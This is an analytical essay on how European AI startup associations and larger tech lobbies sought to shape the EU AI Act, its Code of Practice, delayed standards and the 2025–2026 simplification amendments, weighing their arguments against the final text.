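Defenders of a compute threshold wanted it as a first filter. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, proposed in *AI Act Trilogue* that compute should define the top tier "initially". Developers have to plan and pay for compute before training, so the figure is available before anyone uses the model. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) wrote that reporting compute takes little extra work because developers already track it, but they preferred to base the upper tier on a model's impact, measured for example by the number of paying customers or of applications built on it. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available only after release, too late to trigger testing beforehand.

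The Forum also warned that a fixed number would need constant updating and be easy to get around. This objection has held up better. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), the link between compute and capability is weakened by more efficient training, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Compute is a reasonable basis for choosing which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of danger. Lawmakers provided for updates to the number, but it was still 10^25 in the law as amended in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

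### KI Bundesverband between developers and their customers

KI Bundesverband published its own statement on 30 November, a week before the final trilogue, under its English name, the German AI Association (2023). It agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on high-risk uses instead of models. It called FLOP thresholds impractical and remained "critical of a tiered approach" that singled out models for systemic risk without clear criteria. The Forum had accepted tiers five weeks earlier, so its position now differed somewhat from that of its largest German member.

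The association disagreed with the governments on one point. It wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, including documentation for the firms that build on their models. It backed the part of the Commission's compromise that created such duties.

The mixture reflects the association's membership, which includes both model developers and companies that build on their models. A small company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model must meet the duties for high-risk systems, but only the model's developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests. Without that information, the small company has to run expensive tests of its own or accept a legal risk it cannot judge. The developer worries about cost and about revealing trade secrets. The association said that firms using models outnumbered developers and were often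 small.

The association also argued that poor documentation would eventually hurt European developers. Customers would turn to suppliers, mostly the largest companies, that could afford to cover their legal costs if a model's output led to a legal dispute. This is a good argument for documentation, but it is hard to reconcile with the association's support for a paper that would have postponed sanctions.

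### Hub France IA and Mistral's campaign

Hub France IA had taken a cautious line before Mistral existed. Its working group's *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement*, published in February 2023, expressed doubt that the developers of a pre-trained model could foresee every use, especially when many people had contributed to an open-source project. The group asked for duties scaled to the provider's situation so as not to burden startups. It also wanted the high-risk requirements to work in practice for systems built on general-purpose AI, and questioned how a firm could meet them without knowing the final use.

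Mistral, founded in spring 2023, made a similar argument more bluntly. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write both malware and useful software. In November he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a post quoted by Willison (2023). Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, had already answered this in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that some risks depend on the use but only the original developer can deal with others. Mensch's comparison is also flawed because a programming language, unlike a model, does not come with behaviour learned from data its users have never seen.

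Mistral had its own political connections. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and helped initiate an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the draft rules. Mistral's three founders signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023). Company representatives also dined with President Macron. Hub France IA hosts the Forum's October statement on its website, but Mistral did not sign the statement, and there is no evidence that Hub France IA lobbied on Mistral's behalf. After the deal, Hub France IA's *Intelligence Artificielle Générative* (2024) called for balanced and gradual application of the Act and support for open source. Both could benefit Mistral and its French competitors.

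### The rival lobbies

The larger technology associations' position was closer to that of the three governments than to the Forum's October plan. In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), DigitalEurope and 32 national bodies, including Germany's Bitkom, asked only for transparency standards and said nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". They also cited the upper end of the Commission's cost estimate for a company with 50 employees, but that estimate covered rules for high-risk products, not foundation models.

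Bitkom (2023) went further on 5 December and endorsed "binding self-regulation" by name. It argued that developers could not anticipate every use and that fixed rules would soon be outdated. On 27 November, in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), trade groups including CCIA and BSA, which represent large American companies among others, objected to tiers. They did want the Act to include a mechanism for developers to share information with the firms deploying their models, which was also KI Bundesverband's main request for small firms.

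The European DIGITAL SME Alliance shared this concern for small business but drew the opposite conclusion. Its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the final trilogue, welcomed lighter rules for models from startups and medium-sized firms but called for outside conformity assessments for dominant providers. Without these assessments, it said, dominant providers would push compliance work onto their customers. It proposed defining the largest models by a combination of computing power and numbers of end users and business users. The Alliance's plan would have protected both small developers and small customers, which neither the Forum's plan nor the governments' paper did.

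### The startup argument and its critics

Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of hiding behind European startups to get their way. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, it counted 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to the group's March 2024 article. The article also cited company papers, obtained by LobbyControl, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. Yet in October Aleph Alpha had signed the Forum's statement, which supported duties for every model. It is not unusual for a company to support a compromise in public and ask ministers for more in private, but this makes the joint statement a poor guide to what Aleph Alpha wanted.

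In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already under way during the negotiations. The timing makes that a fair question, but the investment alone is not enough to answer it. Mistral sold models, so it had its own reasons to oppose rules on them.

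In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis criticized the three governments' paper on different grounds, arguing that it would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. This objection is more damaging to the startup argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives, and KI Bundesverband had conceded much of it. Bareis weakened his case by counting Mistral, which had about 20 employees, among the technology giants.

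The Stanford researchers asked developers who complained of compliance costs to say which requirements were expensive. They judged that basic transparency would cost little because developers already had most of the information, but they left out the cost of lawyers, a large omission for a startup without a legal department.

The claim that startups merely repeated the arguments of large companies only partly fits the associations' positions. Google and Microsoft also wanted regulation to focus on uses, and KI Bundesverband's November statement was compatible with that. But Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the draft, while the Forum proposed outside testers and auditors for every closed model, including those of Microsoft's partner OpenAI. In mid-October Microsoft had asked for rules covering only the most capable models, which would have been better for a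 small developer with a closed model than the Forum's proposal.

### What the final Act says

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the main requests with the final text.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| No FLOP threshold | Forum, KI Bundesverband | Refused: Article 51 sets one at 10^25 |
| Self-regulation in place of legal duties | Three governments, Bitkom | Refused: Articles 53 to 55 impose legal duties, with a voluntary code to help firms comply |
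| Documentation for firms building on models | Parliament, Forum, KI Bundesverband | Granted in Article 53 |
| No further duties for open models that publish their documentation | Forum | Partly granted in Article 53, but not for models with systemic risk |
| Outside red-teaming and audits for all closed models | Forum | Refused: Article 55 requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk, and not necessarily by outsiders |
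| Copyright rules limited to showing compliance with existing law | KI Bundesverband | Partly granted: Article 53 requires a compliance policy, but also a public summary of training content |
| User numbers as a criterion | Spain, DIGITAL SME Alliance | Partly granted in Annex XIII |

The threshold in Article 51 is only a presumption. Under Article 52, a provider that crosses it must notify the Commission but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Commission must presume that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A small European developer with a very successful model could therefore still be placed in the higher tier.

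Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a training summary, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. The Forum's plan was nearly the reverse, since every developer would document its model and open models would be exempt from the heavier duties, however powerful they were. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 55 adds risk management, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk.

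Others had already proposed the requests that succeeded. Parliament had included documentation for downstream firms in June, months before the Forum or KI Bundesverband published their statements. Spain's October proposal took user numbers into account weeks before the DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for this. Mozilla had called for lighter duties on open-source developers in August. The associations may have helped keep these ideas in the text, but the published record does not show it. The model developers themselves more plausibly had influence, given their access to the governments that nearly stopped the deal. After the deal, Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

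## 2024 to 2026: the Code of Practice, delayed deadlines and simplification

### The Code of Practice

When the Council adopted the AI Act in May 2024, Daniel Abbou said that the decisive phase was only now beginning. He warned in a press release that the law's success would depend on all member states applying it in the same way (KI Bundesverband, 2024). Companies also still lacked detailed instructions for meeting the Act's general duties. The GPAI Code of Practice was to provide these for general-purpose models, and harmonised standards for high-risk systems.

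Thirteen experts chosen by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for GPAI models began to apply. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

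The Forum, KI Bundesverband and Hub France IA have no known public position on the Code, either from the drafting period or after July 2025. They may have commented without publishing anything. On the website AsktheEU, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for documents including lists of participants and about 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone. Still, the lack of a public position is surprising, because the Forum and KI Bundesverband had campaigned on the underlying rules in 2023. One likely reason is that few of their members train large models.

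The Code also mattered to firms that build on other companies' models. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which took part in the working groups, objected that model developers would send their risk management documents only to the AI Office, so a company building a product on a model would not learn how the developer had judged the model's risks. KI Bundesverband had raised a similar problem in 2023. The model developer Aleph Alpha, which had co-signed the Forum's 2023 statement, explained in *A Signature and a Stance* that it had contributed to the drafting at the AI Office's invitation and had then signed the Code.

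Other associations made the startup case against the draft. In spring 2025, their joint statement *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, and asked for fewer reporting duties and clearer rules for companies that modify someone else's model. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* is a shorter version. Each version has 15 signatories, although Allied for Startups mentions only 12 organisations besides itself. The lists differ by one name, with France's Numeum only on the longer version and Danish Entrepreneurs only on the shorter one. Neither list includes the Forum, KI Bundesverband or Hub France IA. The "Digital Poland Association" on both lists is not the Digital Poland foundation, which is the Forum's Polish member. Most signatories are general technology or industry associations,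 such as Bitkom, so the statement is weak evidence of what startups in particular wanted.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that business already had too much say. In a joint investigation that Euronews reported in April 2025, they found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced models. Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final text as simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but found its checking duties vague and its paperwork excessive.

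### Standards that came too late

The Forum and its German member were much more active on high-risk systems, where companies were waiting for standards. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once a standard is finished, the Commission must check it and publish it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption of conformity applies, which can take several months.

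The table gives the timetable as it stood in early 2025, according to Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| 31 August 2025 | Expected new deadline |
| Early 2026 | Expected publication in the Official Journal |
| 15 July 2026 | Forecast vote on the cybersecurity standard |
| 29 July 2026 | Forecast votes on the standards for quality management and conformity assessment |
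| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |

Kilian and colleagues calculated that publication in early 2026 would leave companies six to eight months to adapt. Even this was optimistic, because their own paper forecast a vote on the quality management standard four days before the duties began. A provider of hiring software could not have followed the standard in time.

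Standards are voluntary, so providers could still have complied without them, but the delay removed the cheapest way to do so. Providers could have paid lawyers and technical experts to argue that their systems met the Act's requirements, which is expensive and gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission could also have written substitute rules, called common specifications, though in general only after the standards bodies had missed their deadline.

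To find out how long adoption would take, Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Most considered the August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that complying with a single technical standard typically takes 12 months, even with outside help, and gave the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. The standards bodies were working on about 35 documents for the AI Act. A firm could work on several at once, but small firms would have few people to do it.

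The interviewees expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology firms cited annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Some companies that already worked under strict rules, such as those for medical devices, were more confident of meeting the deadline. Young companies in fields with little previous regulation, such as education, were in the hardest position.

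These are forecasts from companies that stood to gain from a delay, and the sample was too small and too mixed to show how common each problem was. The authors were not neutral either. Robert Kilian, the head of CertifAI, sat on KI Bundesverband's board, and Dominik Ebel also worked for CertifAI. Linda Jäck worked for the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. But a delay would cost CertifAI early testing business, so the company also had a reason to oppose one. The argument about the timetable is sounder than the cost figures because it rests mainly on the standards bodies' own schedule.

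Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, wrote in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (2025) that by October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published only 15 of 45 planned standards, and the Commission had published none. The higher total of 45 presumably reflects a different way of counting. He added that only eight countries had clearly designated the authorities that would supervise the market. He asked that enforcement against small and medium-sized firms begin no earlier than six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were in place.

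### The Forum's demands of October 2025

The Forum set out its demands on 14 October 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)*. The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, on 19 November. The table compares the two on the AI Act.

| Forum's demand | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties and penalties by at least 12 to 24 months | Accepted: duties would begin 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
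| Remove or clarify Article 4 on AI literacy | Largely accepted: governments and the Commission would encourage literacy, and companies would lose their direct duty |
| End registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Accepted, but providers would still have to document why a system was exempt |
| Presume that a system conforms after it completes a sandbox | Not included, though the AI Office could run a sandbox at EU level |
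| Apply high-risk duties for regulated products through sector law | Mostly not included, though assessment bodies would get a simpler approval procedure |

The amendment in force since 27 July 2026 granted the delay. High-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, 12 months later than planned. Both delays fall within the range the Forum had asked for. The other rows show only what the Commission proposed, not the final law. Parliament voted on a compromise amendment from two of its committees, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2026).

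To justify the delay, the Forum cited "previous studies" showing that the standards would take at least 12 months to implement. It named none, but the figure and the Forum's request for early access to near-final drafts both match those of Kilian and colleagues. Some of the Forum's evidence therefore probably came from a board member of its own German association. The Forum also stated the finding less precisely, since the interviewees had been talking about a single standard.

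Many others wanted more time. In July 2025, 44 business leaders asked for a two-year postponement and the German government was leaning towards a postponement too, according to Heuking's *AI Act* (2025), a law firm newsletter. Bitkom also wanted a 24-month delay. The Commission's plan to tie the start date to the readiness of standards was closer to Toffaletti's request than to the Forum's.

Article 4 requires providers and deployers to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Forum complained that companies could not tell whom the article covered or how to comply. A small firm could reasonably wonder, for example, whether an accountant who uses a chatbot needs a course. Clarifying the article would have solved this problem without removing the duty.

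The Forum's case against registration is weaker. The original Act required providers that judged their own systems exempt under Article 6(3) to register them in an EU database. The Forum called this unnecessary but gave no figure for the cost. Registration is a small burden compared with the full high-risk duties, and it lets supervisors see which providers have exempted themselves. Without it, a company that wrongly exempted its hiring software might go unnoticed until a rejected applicant complained.

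The Forum pointed to a real flaw in the sandboxes. A startup that completes one receives written confirmation, which it can cite as evidence, but a regulator may still conclude that its system breaks the rules. A presumption of conformity would give founders a better reason to take part, but it would need careful limits because developers keep changing their software after a test. It would also have helped few firms at first, since only Spain had a sandbox ready by May 2025, according to Toffaletti.

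The demand on sector law concerns products such as medical devices and machinery, whose makers already need approval under other EU rules. The original Act applied its high-risk duties to these products directly, while for cars and aircraft it left the details to later changes in sector law. The Forum wanted to integrate the duties into existing rules for every sector in Annex I. Doreen Soeder of the medical software company Tiplu described a version in which the body that already assesses her company's products would add the AI requirements to its checklist. That would remove a duplicate assessment while keeping the safeguards. If lawmakers instead waited for each sector's rules to change, some products could go years without AI-specific requirements.

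Other parts of the Forum's statement went well beyond removing duplicates. The Forum wanted data processing needed for compliance with the AI Act to "automatically qualify as lawful" under the GDPR. It also wanted companies to be allowed to reuse personal data for training and testing where this served compliance or "demonstrable safety improvements". Checking a hiring tool for bias does require sensitive data, and the Forum proposed safeguards such as pseudonymisation for that purpose. But almost any developer can say that more data makes a system safer, so allowing reuse on those grounds would substantially change privacy law, though the Forum presented it as simplification.

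In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), the European AI Forum welcomed the Commission's proposal and said that it included many of the Forum's own proposals. The press release also credits "long-standing demands of the AI Federal Association", a literal translation of KI Bundesverband, so the German association evidently wrote the text first and the Forum adapted it. The Forum also warned that lawmakers might not finish before August 2026. Lawmakers met that date, but the amendment took effect only six days before the original deadline, so companies had to plan for months without knowing which date would apply.

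### The case against delay

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) supports a delay but also contains much of the civil society case against reopening the Act. The researchers held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. KI Bundesverband supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks, and Kilian again co-wrote it.

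Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, said that businesses had helped cause the delays and were now using them to reopen the debate, which he called "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical". His criticism fits large companies better than startups, because large firms, many of them American, dominate the standards committees, while most of the small firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed rarely took part. But the postponement covers companies of all sizes, so people whose job applications go through high-risk software have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

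A delay is also awkward for companies that prepared on time. Some growing startups had been aligning their products with the expected standards since mid-2023. Empion, the startup that KI Bundesverband's von Mutius co-leads, prepared early. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, told Hacker and colleagues that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that the company would be ready, but she complained that many countries still had no working supervisory authority. Her account suggests that some startups could meet the law's requirements and were struggling more with the institutions around it.

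Hacker and colleagues concluded that simplification should make the rules clearer without weakening protection. They accepted the argument about late standards and suggested applying the high-risk rules from August 2027 and enforcing them from August 2028. Their alternative was to suspend enforcement only for small and medium-sized firms until those firms had time to adopt the standards. This would have addressed the startup argument more precisely, because large companies would have kept the original date.

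They rejected a general exemption for small firms because a biased hiring system does the same harm whatever the size of the firm that made it. They also proposed tightening some rules by banning the use of biometric systems to identify people in recordings after the event, with narrow exceptions, and by bringing the labelling of AI-generated content forward to February 2026. The Forum wanted labels to be mandatory only for high-risk or potentially misleading content, and more leniency for small firms that did their best with the available technology.

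In its October newsletter, the Forum summarised the researchers' work without discussing these differences. It repeated their conclusion that simplification should bring clarity and coordination instead of deregulation. In the November press release, it answered critics of the delay by saying that companies wanted to meet all the requirements but could not do so properly without standards. This is a good defence of a temporary postponement, but it does not justify ending registration or loosening the rules on personal data, since those changes would remain after the standards arrived.

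### The Advisory Forum and the turn to sovereignty

In June 2026 the Commission named the 174 members of the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. The European AI Forum reported that it had won a seat, as had KI Bundesverband and the Lithuanian and Czech associations. It did not mention Hub France IA. Four seats out of 174 are too few to win a vote on their own, but they give the associations regular access to officials working on standards and guidance.

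By then the Forum was giving more attention to other subjects. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter of 2 March about large, publicly co-financed computing centres, asked the EU to exclude bids dominated by non-European cloud companies and to give European startups priority access. Here the Forum's demands ran directly against the interests of the large American providers. The letter's footer names KI Bundesverband and its sister academy, another sign that the German group does much of the Forum's work.

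In June, after the United States restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, the Forum called for an AI Sovereignty Summit to agree on a binding plan for European AI. That month it also told the Commission that uncertainty over copyright in training data had become a bigger obstacle than a lack of AI rules, and asked for a standard way for rights holders to opt out.
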